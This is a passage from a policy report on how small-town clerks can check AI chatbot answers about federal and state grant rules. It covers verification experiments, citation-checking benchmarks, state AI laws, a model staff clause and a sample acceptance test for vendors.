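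The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, which probably made its explanations more persuasive than a neutral review would have been. But a clerk who reads an answer and types "why?" gives it much the same instruction.

Passages are less useful when an answer combines information from several parts of an article. People with the full text were the most accurate on those questions. Determining eligibility for a grant often requires combining information in the same way.

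Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI's own judgment was correct, people checking facts were right 79 percent of the time if they saw the evidence it had found, and 71 percent if they didn't. When the AI's judgment was wrong, seeing the evidence did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Other kinds of assistance led people to rely on the AI too much. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

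The most encouraging trial used real legal documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for the Los Angeles court that reviews debt-collection cases in which the defendant never responded. The tool checks whether a file of about 55 pages meets each of seven legal requirements. It picks out supporting quotations before it writes a recommendation, and ordinary software discards any quotation it can't find in the file. The user sees the recommendation with the remaining quotations and can open the page each one came from.

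The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases. Students with the tool were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster than students without it. Those using the tool caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. Accuracy barely improved on the requirement that involved comparing the amounts in two documents.

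A town's task is harder in one way, because a clerk reading a grant notice usually has to work out what the requirements are. The students only had to decide whether each file met the court's requirements, which lawyers had already listed.

### Automated citation checking

AI can also do some of the checking. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) describes a test built at Princeton University from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from the briefs, added some AI-written summaries of court decisions, and asked models to find what was wrong. The models could search the web and a free database of court decisions. GPT-5 found 82.8 percent of the errors.

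Their later paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), gives somewhat different figures for GPT-5 and adds results for Claude Opus 4.8, run in the coding tool Claude Code.

| Type of error | GPT-5, earlier summary | GPT-5, later paper | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Citation leads to a different case | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Words misquoted | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
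| Decision misdescribed | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

A high detection rate can come with many false alarms. In the later paper, only 41 percent of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained real errors, compared with 76 percent for Claude. An office using GPT-5 this way would spend more than half its follow-up time on citations that were fine.

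The perfect score for nonexistent cases may also overstate how well the models catch a chatbot's invented citations. Liu and colleagues made up their citations using series of law reports that don't exist, while chatbots usually cite real series when they invent a case. Still, GPT-5 was almost as good at spotting a real citation attached to the wrong case, which is closer to what chatbots produce.

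Finding a citation is easier than confirming what it says because a lookup only compares a short string of names and numbers with a list. To confirm the content, the checker has to get the full text, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it means what the AI said it does. The checker also has to rule out an exception somewhere else, and no search result will show that none exists. The clerk with the pump station could have confirmed in seconds that the Uniform Guidance has a section allowing some purchases without competition. It would have taken longer to see that the section didn't cover a job several firms could do.

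A checker is also more likely to make mistakes when it can't access the text. In the test, the free database lacked 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. Federal grant rules are easier to check because the whole CFR is free online, so a section number that isn't there is almost certainly wrong. But failing to find a state agency's manual online is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

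### A procedure for two people

The procedure below is for an office with a clerk and one colleague, such as a part-time treasurer. It draws on the experiments above and on the ways grant rules are easily misread, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Misreadings it can catch | Misreadings it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the place, date and program in the question | Wrong-jurisdiction answers; answers for the wrong fiscal year or award date | Any error the model makes despite the details |
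| 2. Obtain the controlling text from the official source | Invented sections; errors copied from summaries | Conditions in a document nobody thought to obtain |
| 3. Find the exact sentence behind the answer | Invented provisions; false quotations | Exceptions and definitions elsewhere |
| 4. Read the definitions, exceptions and cross-references | Dropped exceptions; ordinary meanings used for defined terms | Unpublished procedures |
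| 5. Confirm the effective date | Outdated answers; proposed rules presented as final; new rules applied too early | A current rule that the reader misunderstands |
| 6. Ask the program officer in writing | Guesses at local procedure; wrong readings of unclear terms | The officer's own mistakes; problems the question left out |
| 7. Keep a record | None by itself, though it helps somebody find and correct an error later | Everything, if nobody looks at it again |

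For the third step, the clerk can imitate the Los Angeles tool by hand, asking the chatbot for the section number and exact words it relied on, then searching the official document for those words. If they aren't there, the answer needs further checking. This is a stronger test than reading the answer to see whether it makes sense, which may be all Kingsland's reviewers did when they missed a zoning district that didn't exist.

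It makes sense for the colleague to read the text and write down a conclusion before seeing the chatbot's answer, because wrong suggestions in the caseworker trial misled people who would otherwise have been right. The clerk and the colleague can then compare conclusions. A clerk who is alone in the office that week can do something similar by reading the notice before opening the chatbot.

### One eligibility question

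Suppose a state agency offers federally funded grants for new water meters, and its notice limits them to towns with fewer than 5,000 residents. In December 2026, a town clerk uploads the notice to a chatbot and asks whether the town can apply. The chatbot finds a population of 5,060 on the town's website and answers no.

The clerk asks again, this time giving the state, the program, today's date and the town's July-to-June fiscal year, and the AI still answers no. Adding details was sensible, but the town's location and the date weren't the problem.

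The sentence limiting grants to towns with fewer than 5,000 residents is in the notice, word for word. An office that stopped here would have confirmed the chatbot's source and given up on the grant. Next the clerk checks the agency's website and finds an amendment, posted in November, that the uploaded copy didn't include.

The treasurer, who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer, reads the definitions at the back. They define "residents" as the 2020 census count, which was 4,910 for this town, so the town is small enough after all.

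But the treasurer also finds a condition that excludes any applicant with an overdue single audit and refers to the Uniform Guidance for the details. The town spent $850,000 of federal money in the year ending June 30, 2025, and skipped the audit because a chatbot had said the threshold was $1 million.

Checking the effective date shows that the older, lower threshold still applied to that fiscal year, so the town owed an audit report by March 31, 2026. The amendment gives the town four more weeks to apply, moving the deadline from January 15 to February 12.

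The clerk now emails the program officer, quoting the condition and asking whether the town may apply while an auditor completes the overdue report. The officer replies that it may, as long as the town files the report before the agency makes the award, and cites the paragraph of the notice that allows this. The citation matters because, as the Supreme Court's decisions on mistaken advice show, an official's assurance may not protect the town if the rules don't support it.

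Finally, the clerk saves the notice, the amendment, the chatbot's answer and the officer's email in the grant folder, with a line explaining the decision. If the clerk leaves, the next one will know why the audit has to come first.

The correct answer was therefore "yes, on one condition". If the town had relied on the chatbot's "no", it would have lost the grant with no record of the mistake. Checking only the population would have led to an unconditional "yes" and an application that the agency had to reject.

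### How many errors remain

In a hypothetical but plausible case, an office asks a chatbot 200 questions about rules in a year, and 10 percent of the answers, or 20, are wrong. A clerk who reads the official text and catches three-quarters of the errors leaves 5. If the treasurer then catches three-quarters of the rest, about 1 remains.

That last step is too optimistic, because the errors one careful reader misses tend to be the hard ones. Suppose four of the remaining five can be caught only by checking a state agreement that neither person has. The treasurer might catch the fifth but will miss the other four, so on average about 4.25 errors remain.

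An office might instead put every question to a second chatbot and look into the rule only when the two disagree. An error then survives only if both chatbots give the same wrong answer. The expected number of surviving errors is

*N* × *e* × *q* × *s*

where *N* is the number of questions, *e* is the first chatbot's error rate, *q* is the chance that the second is also wrong when the first is wrong, and *s* is the chance that they then give the same wrong answer.

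If the second chatbot also has a 10 percent error rate, its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, and each question has three equally likely wrong answers, the two chatbots would give the same wrong answer about 0.7 times a year (200 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.33).

Real models are much less independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Suppose that *s* is 0.87 and that the second chatbot is wrong on 60 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, which is my guess. Comparing their answers would then miss 200 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.87, or about 10 errors, which is about half of the first chatbot's wrong answers.

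The two chatbots would disagree about 37 times a year if their mistakes were unrelated, counting the times when only the second was wrong, but only about 18 times if they shared mistakes. An office could easily take the smaller number as a sign of reliability, even though the pair with shared mistakes is worse.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In the Colombian test, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent, but the majority didn't always choose that answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to share mistakes, and that more accurate models were too. An office that wants a second opinion from a chatbot should therefore at least use one from a different developer.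 Models have more ways to disagree on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, so the 87 percent figure may overstate the problem for a clerk.

Asking a chatbot to check its own reading of a regulation or grant rule offers little assurance, since models often repeat the same wrong answer. Sabety and Asad suggest prompting a tool to "double-check" the total expenses in a grant report. That is reasonable for a sum, which a clerk can confirm in a spreadsheet.

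People can also make the same mistake as a model. A treasurer who checks the audit threshold against an accounting firm's old web page may be using the same page that the chatbot's error came from.

### Help that towns can share

Some questions need a person who knows more than anybody in the office. The best person to ask depends on who wrote the rule.

The state agency is usually the one to ask about a condition in a state-run grant. It knows its own unpublished procedures, can sometimes approve an exception, and costs nothing to ask. It will also judge the town's spending later, so its reading counts for more than an outsider's. However, its replies are slow and its view is limited to its own program, so a grant officer may know nothing about the state's bidding law.

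A municipal league, which represents a state's towns and cities, is a better source for questions that all its members face, such as how state law requires them to advertise a contract. It is less likely to have read a particular town's award agreement. Universities do similar work in some states. For example, the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* gives North Carolina officials a law professor's advice on what to ask before buying a chatbot.

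Regional councils, which do planning and other work for a group of local governments, may have managed the same grant for a neighboring town. Their staff are a good source on practical matters, such as how to arrange invoices for the state. But they may not be lawyers, and a mistaken habit at the council can spread to every town it serves.

Only a lawyer can properly advise the town on its legal position under its own documents. Sharing a lawyer with other towns makes that advice more affordable. If ten towns have the same question and split the cost of three hours at $300 an hour, each pays $90. Sharing works less well when the towns are competing for the same grant, because the lawyer may have a conflict of interest.

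A town that gets a lawyer's letter should be careful about pasting it into a public chatbot. McKamie describes a February 2026 case in which a federal judge in New York ruled that documents a defendant had made with a consumer chatbot were not confidential legal communications. The judge also found that giving a lawyer's advice to such a service might end the legal protection for that advice. A Michigan court protected AI-related material the same month, but the facts were different.

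McKamie proposes that the Texas Municipal League and the state's city attorneys' association negotiate discounted licenses for secure AI tools, and that municipal lawyers publish best practices together. But the UNC School of Government warns that even a tool limited to chosen documents repeats whatever is outdated or contradictory in them. The school recommends testing a tool with a question its documents can't answer, and asking the same question several times.

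Staff may not use an AI tool that their office buys. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot that answered from vetted sources and linked to them. About 65 percent of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each. Use declined over time, but it declined less at sites that participated actively in training and where colleagues helped one another.

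### Is the checking worth the time?

For some questions, checking the AI's answer takes longer than reading the notice would have. The water-meter question might take the two of them a couple of hours, plus the wait for a reply, while the chatbot answered in seconds.

The trials give mixed evidence on whether AI saves time. Caseworkers who saw suggestions took about as long per question as those who didn't (37 seconds against 38), even though they weren't checking anything. The law students in the Los Angeles trial did check and still saved a quarter of their time. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they could produce it. Finding a deadline in a 90-page notice is one such task, but deciding whether any exception applies is not, because the clerk has to read nearly as much to verify the answer as to work it out.

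An office can match the amount of checking to what is at stake. Suppose a full check takes two hours of staff time at $40 an hour, 10 percent of answers are wrong, and the check catches three-quarters of the errors. The check then pays for itself when a wrong answer would cost more than $80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.75), or about $1,070. If only one misreading in five led to a loss, that loss would have to exceed about $5,300. A five-minute check of a deadline costs a little over $3 and is nearly always worth it.

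McKamie proposes tiers of AI use for city attorneys. Red covers prohibited uses, such as entering confidential records into a public tool or letting AI make a final decision. Yellow covers legal research, which needs two reviewers. Green covers summaries of public documents and first drafts, and a licensed attorney must verify every output. A town without a lawyer can't follow the green rule as written. The tiers also group all summaries of public documents together, whether the town is looking up the page limit in a grant notice or checking if it may skip competitive bidding.

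A small office would probably do better to sort questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do and how hard it would be to undo. For a page limit or a meeting date, a quick search of the official text is enough. Before applying for a grant, the office needs to read the eligibility section and its definitions. Before it signs an award, hires a contractor without competition or skips an audit, it needs to read the full procedure and, if the sum is large, consult a lawyer. Gosciak and colleagues go further and suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions. That advice is harder to follow in a town with nobody else to ask, but the town can still use the chatbot to find the relevant sections and have people decide what they mean.

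The stakes depend on how often the office will use an answer. Even a rule about $200 purchases governs $12,000 of spending a year if the clerk applies it to 60 of them. One careful check, saved where the next clerk can find it, covers every such purchase until the rule changes.

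## What a safety standard for this use could require

No US law appears to set rules specifically for a town clerk who asks a chatbot what a grant notice means. Most laws on government AI cover systems that deal with the public or help make decisions about people, and most rules on checking an AI's legal claims bind only lawyers. A few broader duties apply to the clerk, but they don't specify how to check an answer.

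### What Texas requires

Texas has gone further than most states. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers cities, counties and school districts as well as state agencies. It bars them from scoring people by their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and bars anyone from deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

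The duty most likely to affect a small town is disclosure. A government that offers the public an AI system must tell each consumer that they are dealing with AI, even if that is obvious. If a town puts a chatbot on its website without this disclosure, the state attorney general must notify the town of the violation in writing before suing. The town then has 60 days to add the disclosure and send a written statement of what it fixed. If it does neither, the penalty for a curable violation like this one is $10,000 to $12,000.

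TRAIGA doesn't cover the clerk's own question. It defines a consumer as a resident acting only in an individual or household context, which excludes anyone asking as part of a job. A resident who asks the town's website chatbot how to run for the council would probably count as a consumer, but the disclosure rule would entitle them only to know that the answer came from an AI system.

A second law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, reaches further. It requires the state's Department of Information Resources to write an AI code of ethics and every local government to adopt it. The department's board approved the code in February 2026. According to *TAC219 General Information*, a summary of the rule by the University of Texas at El Paso, governments must ensure that AI outputs are accurate, and employees should validate results. That probably covers a clerk who uses a chatbot for town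 business, but "validate" could mean checking the answer against the regulation or only rereading the answer.

The same law sets stricter standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make or control decisions about a person's access to a government service. Deciding whether a town may skip competitive bidding doesn't fit that definition. The law also excludes systems intended for preparatory tasks. The stricter standards therefore don't cover a chatbot's reading of a grant rule, even if $200,000 depends on it.

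Texas also requires yearly AI training for local employees and officials who have access to a government computer system and use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, says this includes part-time staff, so it would cover most town clerks. The state had certified 57 courses and rejected 21 by early May 2026, and it offers its own course free, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. TMLIRP's *TX AI Compliance Training*, from an insurance pool for Texas municipalities, advises that AI outputs should be accurate and monitored by people.

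Large governments can organize these duties more easily. EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026) advises school districts to appoint an AI risk officer, set up approval procedures and be able to disable any AI system immediately. In a district with one office manager, that person could easily be the risk officer, the approver and the one using the chatbot.

### Other states

Arkansas's Act 848 of 2025 requires every public body, including towns and school districts, to adopt a written policy on authorized uses of AI, train its employees and have a person make any final decision. The Act defines AI broadly enough to include chatbots, so a town's policy could cover a clerk asking one about a grant. An ordinance prepared for Camden, Arkansas, follows the Act by requiring an employee to review and finalize consequential decisions that involve AI.

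Requiring a human to make the final decision does little to prevent misreadings, because a clerk who hires a contractor on a chatbot's bad advice already meets that requirement.

Few Arkansas counties seem to have complied with Act 848 so far. *Analyzing County Government Implementation of Act 848 of 2025* (University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture, 2026) covers a random sample of 20 of the state's 75 counties. By April 2026, eight months after the Act took effect, only one of the 20, Benton County, had a policy. Benton, a wealthy county that is home to Walmart, copied a template from the state's association of counties. Two of the 20 counties had no website. Because the sample is small, the true share of counties with a policy could have been as high as about a quarter.

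Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions on May 14, 2026, replacing a broad 2024 AI law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law and a companion law on public-facing chatbots take effect on January 1, 2027. CIRSA, a pool that insures Colorado municipalities, warns towns in *Automated Decision-Making and Municipal Chatbots* that both laws could apply to them. A clerk's question to ChatGPT doesn't obviously fall under either law, though the chatbot law may bind the company that runs ChatGPT.

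Many other states have done less. WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, a survey of state laws, notes that many bills on the subject require only reports, pilot projects or task forces. FSU College of Law's *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Florida passed no comprehensive law in 2026. Illinois's new safety law applies mainly to large AI developers, which must have yearly outside audits. ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, written for Illinois counties, suggests that they could still draw on the law when setting purchasing standards. As introduced, New Mexico's *Senate Bill 68* (2026) would require public bodies to have AI policies and training, much as Arkansas does.

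### Courts, lawyers and voluntary frameworks

Courts have the most specific rules on verification. McKamie, who used several AI models to prepare his paper for Texas city attorneys, cites a June 2026 tracker's count of 113 active court orders on AI in lawyers' filings. More than 30 federal district courts require some kind of disclosure or certification. In the appeal involving Athens, Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit held that the lawyer who signs a filing should have personally read and verified every citation in it, whatever its source. These rules apply only to court filings, and very few grant questions reach court.

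Lawyers also have professional duties outside court. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and Texas's Opinion 705 apply the usual duties, such as competence and confidentiality, to lawyers' use of AI. The opinions would cover a city attorney who privately asked a chatbot about a grant and, to some extent, a clerk whose work that attorney supervised, but they don't bind anyone in a town without a lawyer.

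Voluntary frameworks affect the clerk's work only if the town adopts them. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It gives organizations a general method for identifying, measuring and managing risks from AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group that helps local governments manage AI, offers template policies that a town could adapt. McKamie writes that only about 21 of some 22,000 cities and counties had published an AI policy by mid-2025. The source he cites for that number analyzed 21 public policies, so others may have existed.

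Section 200.303 of the Uniform Guidance is the existing rule that best fits this use, though it doesn't mention AI. It requires a grant recipient, including a town that gets its money through a state, to have internal controls that provide reasonable assurance of compliance. An auditor could fairly ask an office that relies on a chatbot how it checks the chatbot's answers. A safety standard could specify what checks would be adequate, which the section doesn't do.

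### What vendors, offices and funders could do

Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, one of several existing proposals for related uses, calls for shared public tests of how well models handle government rules. These tests would let agencies compare products and show vendors what "good enough for government" means. In a pilot with 30 questions about food assistance, one small model answering from memory was right about 40 percent of the time. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the pilot is better evidence that such a test is practical than of the model's accuracy.

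Vals AI advises developers to improve how models search and ask follow-up questions, and advises state agencies to publish more of their procedures. *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies up to* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a tool that fellows of the Aspen Policy Academy built to find gaps in Georgia's AI policies. The fellows insist that each suggestion come with a source that an employee can check. The same requirement would suit answers about grants.

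The table combines these ideas with others that follow from the experiments and cases on related tasks. "Inference" marks a requirement that no organization appears to have proposed for grant advice.

| Who | Requirement | Closest evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Show the controlling text and its date | People caught far more wrong answers when shown passages than when shown an AI's explanation | Inference |
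| Vendor | Name the jurisdiction the answer covers | Models gave other states' Medicaid limits, but nobody has tested whether a label helps | Inference |
| Vendor | Ask for missing facts | Conversation raised food-assistance scores by an uncertain amount | Vals AI |
| Vendor | Decline when it finds no authority | A single good example, from Missouri | Taranukhin and Shwartz, as a way to grade answers |
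| Vendor | Publish accuracy by state and program | None that it improves users' choices | Ponak, in part |
| Office | Check high-stakes readings against the text | Experiments with law students and the public | McKamie, for city attorneys |
| Office | Log those readings | None | Inference |
| Funder | Publish dated, machine-readable rules | Retrieval improved accuracy, and models failed on unpublished procedures | Vals AI, in part |
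| Funder | Answer eligibility questions quickly | Small communities reported unanswered questions, but nobody has tested faster replies | Inference |
| Funder | Report the AI errors it finds | None | Inference |

The best-supported requirement for vendors is that their tools show the text of the rule. The current text may not be the version that applies. A town asking about its 2024–25 audit needs the threshold that applied when its fiscal year began, so the tool has to prompt for that date and show the text that applies to it.

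Deciding when the tool should decline to answer is harder. Suppose an office asks 200 questions a year and an ordinary chatbot gets 20 wrong. A more cautious version declines 60 of the 200, which prevents 15 errors but also loses 45 correct answers. The caution helps only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is probably true of a question about a $240,000 contract, but not of one about a page limit. A standard could therefore require the tool to give the part of the answer it can support and name the office that could answer the rest.

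Legal liability could push vendors to refuse too many questions. A New York bill would make companies liable for harm from chatbots that give legal or other regulated advice, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). Companies might find it cheapest to block all legal questions. Towns with nobody else to ask would lose much more from this than cities with an attorney.

Accuracy figures for each state would be useful but would take a lot of expert time to produce. To estimate a model's accuracy in one state to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs about 96 questions, so 50 states would take 4,800. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that each question takes half an hour to an hour of expert time, which comes to 2,400 to 4,800 hours for one program. Smaller samples can mislead. Vals AI's average scores range from 86 percent on certification periods to 41 percent on benefit denials, but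 the first figure comes from two questions and the second from three. Starting with a few large programs and publishing the number of questions beside every score would be more realistic.

Funders could prevent some errors more cheaply than vendors can detect them. The federal regulations are already online in dated versions, but many funding notices, amendments and state agreements are not in a form that software can easily compare. A funder could attach to each notice a small data file listing its version, effective date, eligible applicants and the other documents it relies on. With such a file, the chatbot in the water-meter example could have detected that the clerk's copy lacked the November amendment.

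Vals AI also suggests that agencies publish an llms.txt file, which points AI models to a website's authoritative pages and can direct users to a hotline. Maryland is one of only two US states and territories that have one. Vals AI offers no evidence that models follow these files, so a funder would be unwise to rely on one alone.

A funder could promise to answer eligibility questions in writing within five working days and extend the deadline for any applicant still waiting. If it also published the answers, one reply would serve every town with the same question. Funders see many of the errors that towns never hear about. A yearly count of these errors by type, without the towns' names, would provide data on grant misreadings that nobody now has.

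### A model clause

A town could adopt a rule for its own staff without waiting for vendors or funders. The following clause is a suggestion, and no government is known to have tried it:

> Before the town relies on an AI tool's answer about a rule to apply for, accept, spend or report on grant money, an employee must read the official wording that applies to that award. If a mistake could cost more than $5,000, a second person must read it too, or the funder must confirm the reading in writing. The clerk keeps the question, the AI's answer and the official wording in the grant file. This rule applies on any device or account. Staff may use AI to find documents, summarize them or prepare drafts without taking these steps.

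The $5,000 limit is close to the point at which a two-hour check saves as much money as it costs, if one misreading in five leads to a loss. The sentence about devices is there because Kingsland's manager used a free account, and a rule limited to software the town had bought would not have covered that account.

A town of 2,000 people might have a full-time clerk, a part-time treasurer and a $250,000 sidewalk grant that comes through the state. In this example, the clause covers 30 questions a year, 10 of which could cost the town more than $5,000. Each question takes half an hour for a first reading and five minutes for filing, and each of the 10 takes another hour for a second reading or an email to the state. The total is 27.5 hours a year, or $1,100 at $40 an hour.

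If 10 percent of the chatbot's answers are wrong and the checks catch three-quarters of the errors, the town avoids about 2.25 misreadings a year. The clause saves the town money if the average misreading would have cost more than about $490.

Suppose the clerk asks whether the grant can pay $9,000 for design work that an engineer did before the award began. The chatbot says yes and cites section 200.459 of the Uniform Guidance, which does allow professional services. A clerk who read only that section would miss the error, because section 200.458 allows costs from before the award only with written approval. Since $9,000 is over the standard's limit, the clerk also needs a second check, from either the treasurer or the state as funder. The treasurer might make the same mistake, but an email to the state would probably reveal the problem, so confirmation from the funder is the better option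 when a cost is unusual.

The example town would also expose two gaps in the draft. If the chatbot wrongly answered that the town was ineligible, the town would do nothing and the clause would never apply. And if a water main burst on a Saturday, the clause would delay a repair that federal rules may allow without competition. Two more sentences would help:

> The same checks apply when a local government decides not to seek a grant because of an AI tool's answer. In an emergency, staff may act first and complete the checks within three working days.

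TRAIGA overrides local ordinances and other local regulations on AI use, but McKamie advises that Texas cities can still govern their own staff's use through administrative policy. A Texas town would therefore do better to put the clause in its staff handbook than in an ordinance. The file is likely to be a public record, so staff need to keep confidential details out of their questions.

### A sample acceptance test

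An acceptance test is a test a product must pass before a buyer accepts it. A test for grant advice has to measure dangerous errors and usefulness separately, because a tool that declined every question would make no dangerous errors but would be useless.

A workable test could have 200 questions, drawn where possible from towns' real logs. Sixty would need only one passage to answer, 60 would need two or more documents, 40 would depend on the state or the date, and 40 would have no answer in the available documents. For those last 40, a good response would identify what was missing and whom to ask. Testers would use the same AI version and settings that a clerk gets.

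The tool would have to meet two pass marks:

- It makes no more than 4 serious errors, meaning answers that would lead a town to break a rule or give up money it could have had.
- It gives at least 170 answers that are both correct and useful.

The first mark is strict because 200 questions can't measure a low error rate very precisely. If a tool's true rate of serious errors is 5 percent, its chance of making 4 or fewer is

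Σ (from *k* = 0 to 4) C(200, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(200 − *k*) ≈ 0.026

or about 1 in 38. A tool that makes exactly 4 errors has an observed rate of 2 percent, and the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 4.5 percent. A fifth error would push that limit above 5 percent.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of meeting the first pass mark |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
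| 2% | 63% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 5% | 3% |

A fairly good tool, with a true rate of 2 percent, would fail more than a third of the time. A larger test would be fairer to it but cost more. For the second mark, a score of 170 is 85 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Testers could reasonably add variety by turning a small set of real questions into many, as Ju and Lee did. But a tool that misunderstands one rule may fail every question based on it, so a test built this way gives a less precise result than its size suggests.

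An AI model can't do all the grading either. If it misgraded whole answers as often as Vals AI's grader misgraded single criteria, it would get about 39 of the 200 wrong, so its grades couldn't reliably show whether a tool had stayed within a limit of 4 serious errors. Experts would have to read the answers, except where software can check a date or dollar figure for an exact match.

A test of 200 questions would take 100 to 200 hours of expert time, by Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate. At $100 an hour, that is $10,000 to $20,000, or $5 to $10 for every resident of the town of 2,000. No town that small should pay for the test alone, but if a municipal league ran it for 100 towns, each would pay $100 to $200. Running the questions would cost much less, about $800 at the roughly $4 per question that the leading model cost in Vals AI's test.

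The town could run its own short test of 20 questions about its state agreement and purchasing policy. The test could quickly show that the tool was bad or that it couldn't read the town's scanned documents. It wouldn't show that the tool was safe, because even if the test found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

### False assurance and changing models

A certificate might make people check less. A tool that passed with 4 serious errors could have a true rate of 4.5 percent, which would mean about 9 serious errors in 200 questions. If the clerk stopped reading the regulations because the tool was certified, the town could end up worse off than with an uncertified tool that the clerk distrusted. Nobody appears to have tested how certification affects checking, but the caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial could hardly tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate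 ones, so they might rely heavily on a certificate.

Publishing results by type of question would be safer than awarding a seal of approval. A clerk who reads "58 of 60 correct when the answer was in one passage, 41 of 60 when it was in several documents" knows which answers to check first. The testers should also publish the margin of error, which for 41 of 60 would be about 12 percentage points.

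Test results go out of date quickly. On the food-assistance leaderboard, some newer models scored lower than their predecessors, so a vendor's update could make a tool worse after it had passed. SB 1964 usefully requires a new assessment of a heightened scrutiny system whenever the system, its data or its intended use changes materially. The Aspen fellows recommend that agencies review their AI policies at least twice a year, and sooner after a new law, a court decision or a change in a vendor's technology.

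A similar rule for grant tools could make a result expire after six months, or earlier if the vendor replaced the model or a major rule changed. Retesting would cost less than the first test because the questions would already exist, though experts would have to update some of the answers. The testers would also need to keep the questions private, because a vendor could otherwise train its model on them and get a high score without making the model more reliable on other questions.

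All this could still be too slow, since vendors sometimes update models every few weeks. This is the best argument for putting the office's duties first. The requirement to read the controlling text applies whichever model the clerk used, so it wouldn't need rewriting when a new one came out.

### Who could enforce a standard

A state attorney general could enforce duties on vendors. TRAIGA gives the Texas attorney general that role for its own requirements and doesn't let private parties sue. But its complaint website is for consumers, and its definition of a consumer excludes a clerk who uses AI for work. A standard for this use would need to let local governments file complaints too.

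State rules on vendors also face federal pressure. A December 2025 executive order identified kinds of state AI law that the federal government should not override, including laws on child safety and data centers. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) argues that federal pressure of this kind helped shift state legislation toward those subjects. Because the order's list also included a state's own purchase and use of AI, a standard written into purchasing contracts might be less likely to be overridden than one imposed on every vendor. However, a purchasing contract would not cover a clerk who uses a free account.

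Funders have more influence over the towns themselves. A federal agency could put the checking requirement in its award terms, and a state could add it to its agreements. Texas already makes compliance with its AI training rule a condition of certain criminal justice grants. But each new condition gives the clerk another rule to read, possibly with a chatbot's help. It would be simpler for OMB to recognize a short clause like the one above as one acceptable way to meet the existing requirement for internal controls. Auditors could then check for it during their existing work.

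Insurance pools might be the most practical enforcers for very small towns. TMLIRP already offers AI training, and CIRSA offers a readiness checklist. A pool could also give a discount to members that adopted a clause and kept the files, though it would have less reason to offer one if its coverage excluded grant repayments.

The Arkansas counties show the risk of relying on mandates. The legislature passed Act 848 with no votes against it, but passing a law doesn't give counties the staff time to comply. The only sampled county that complied used a ready-made template. A standard for small offices would probably spread faster as a one-page form from a municipal league than as a requirement to write a policy.

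### Should good faith reduce the penalty?

TRAIGA offers one model for protecting people who try to comply. It presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. It also gives organizations a reason to look for their own mistakes by protecting a defendant who discovers a violation through testing, feedback or following state guidelines. A defendant who substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI is also protected when an internal review uncovers the violation.

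The 60-day cure period would be less useful for grants. A town can add a missing notice to its website in an afternoon, but it can't collect competing quotes for a pump station it has already built. Protecting the town would require changing how the funder responds to the mistake.

It seems reasonable to separate repayment from punishment. Under the Supreme Court's decisions on mistaken advice, even a careful town has little hope of keeping money that the rules don't allow, but funders often have a choice of remedies. A funder could announce that it would not suspend a town's other grants or seek to bar the town from new ones if the town had read the controlling text, kept its record and reported the mistake itself. Where the rules allow discretion, the funder could also recover only the excess cost, which for the pump station would be $28,000 instead of $192,000.

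Towns might fill their files with screenshots to earn the protection and read no more carefully than before. The funder could discourage this by asking each town to quote the sentence of the rule it relied on and explain in a line how it applied, which is hard to do without reading the rule. Cities with grants departments might also qualify more easily than the small towns that need the protection most, which is a good reason to keep the required record to a page.

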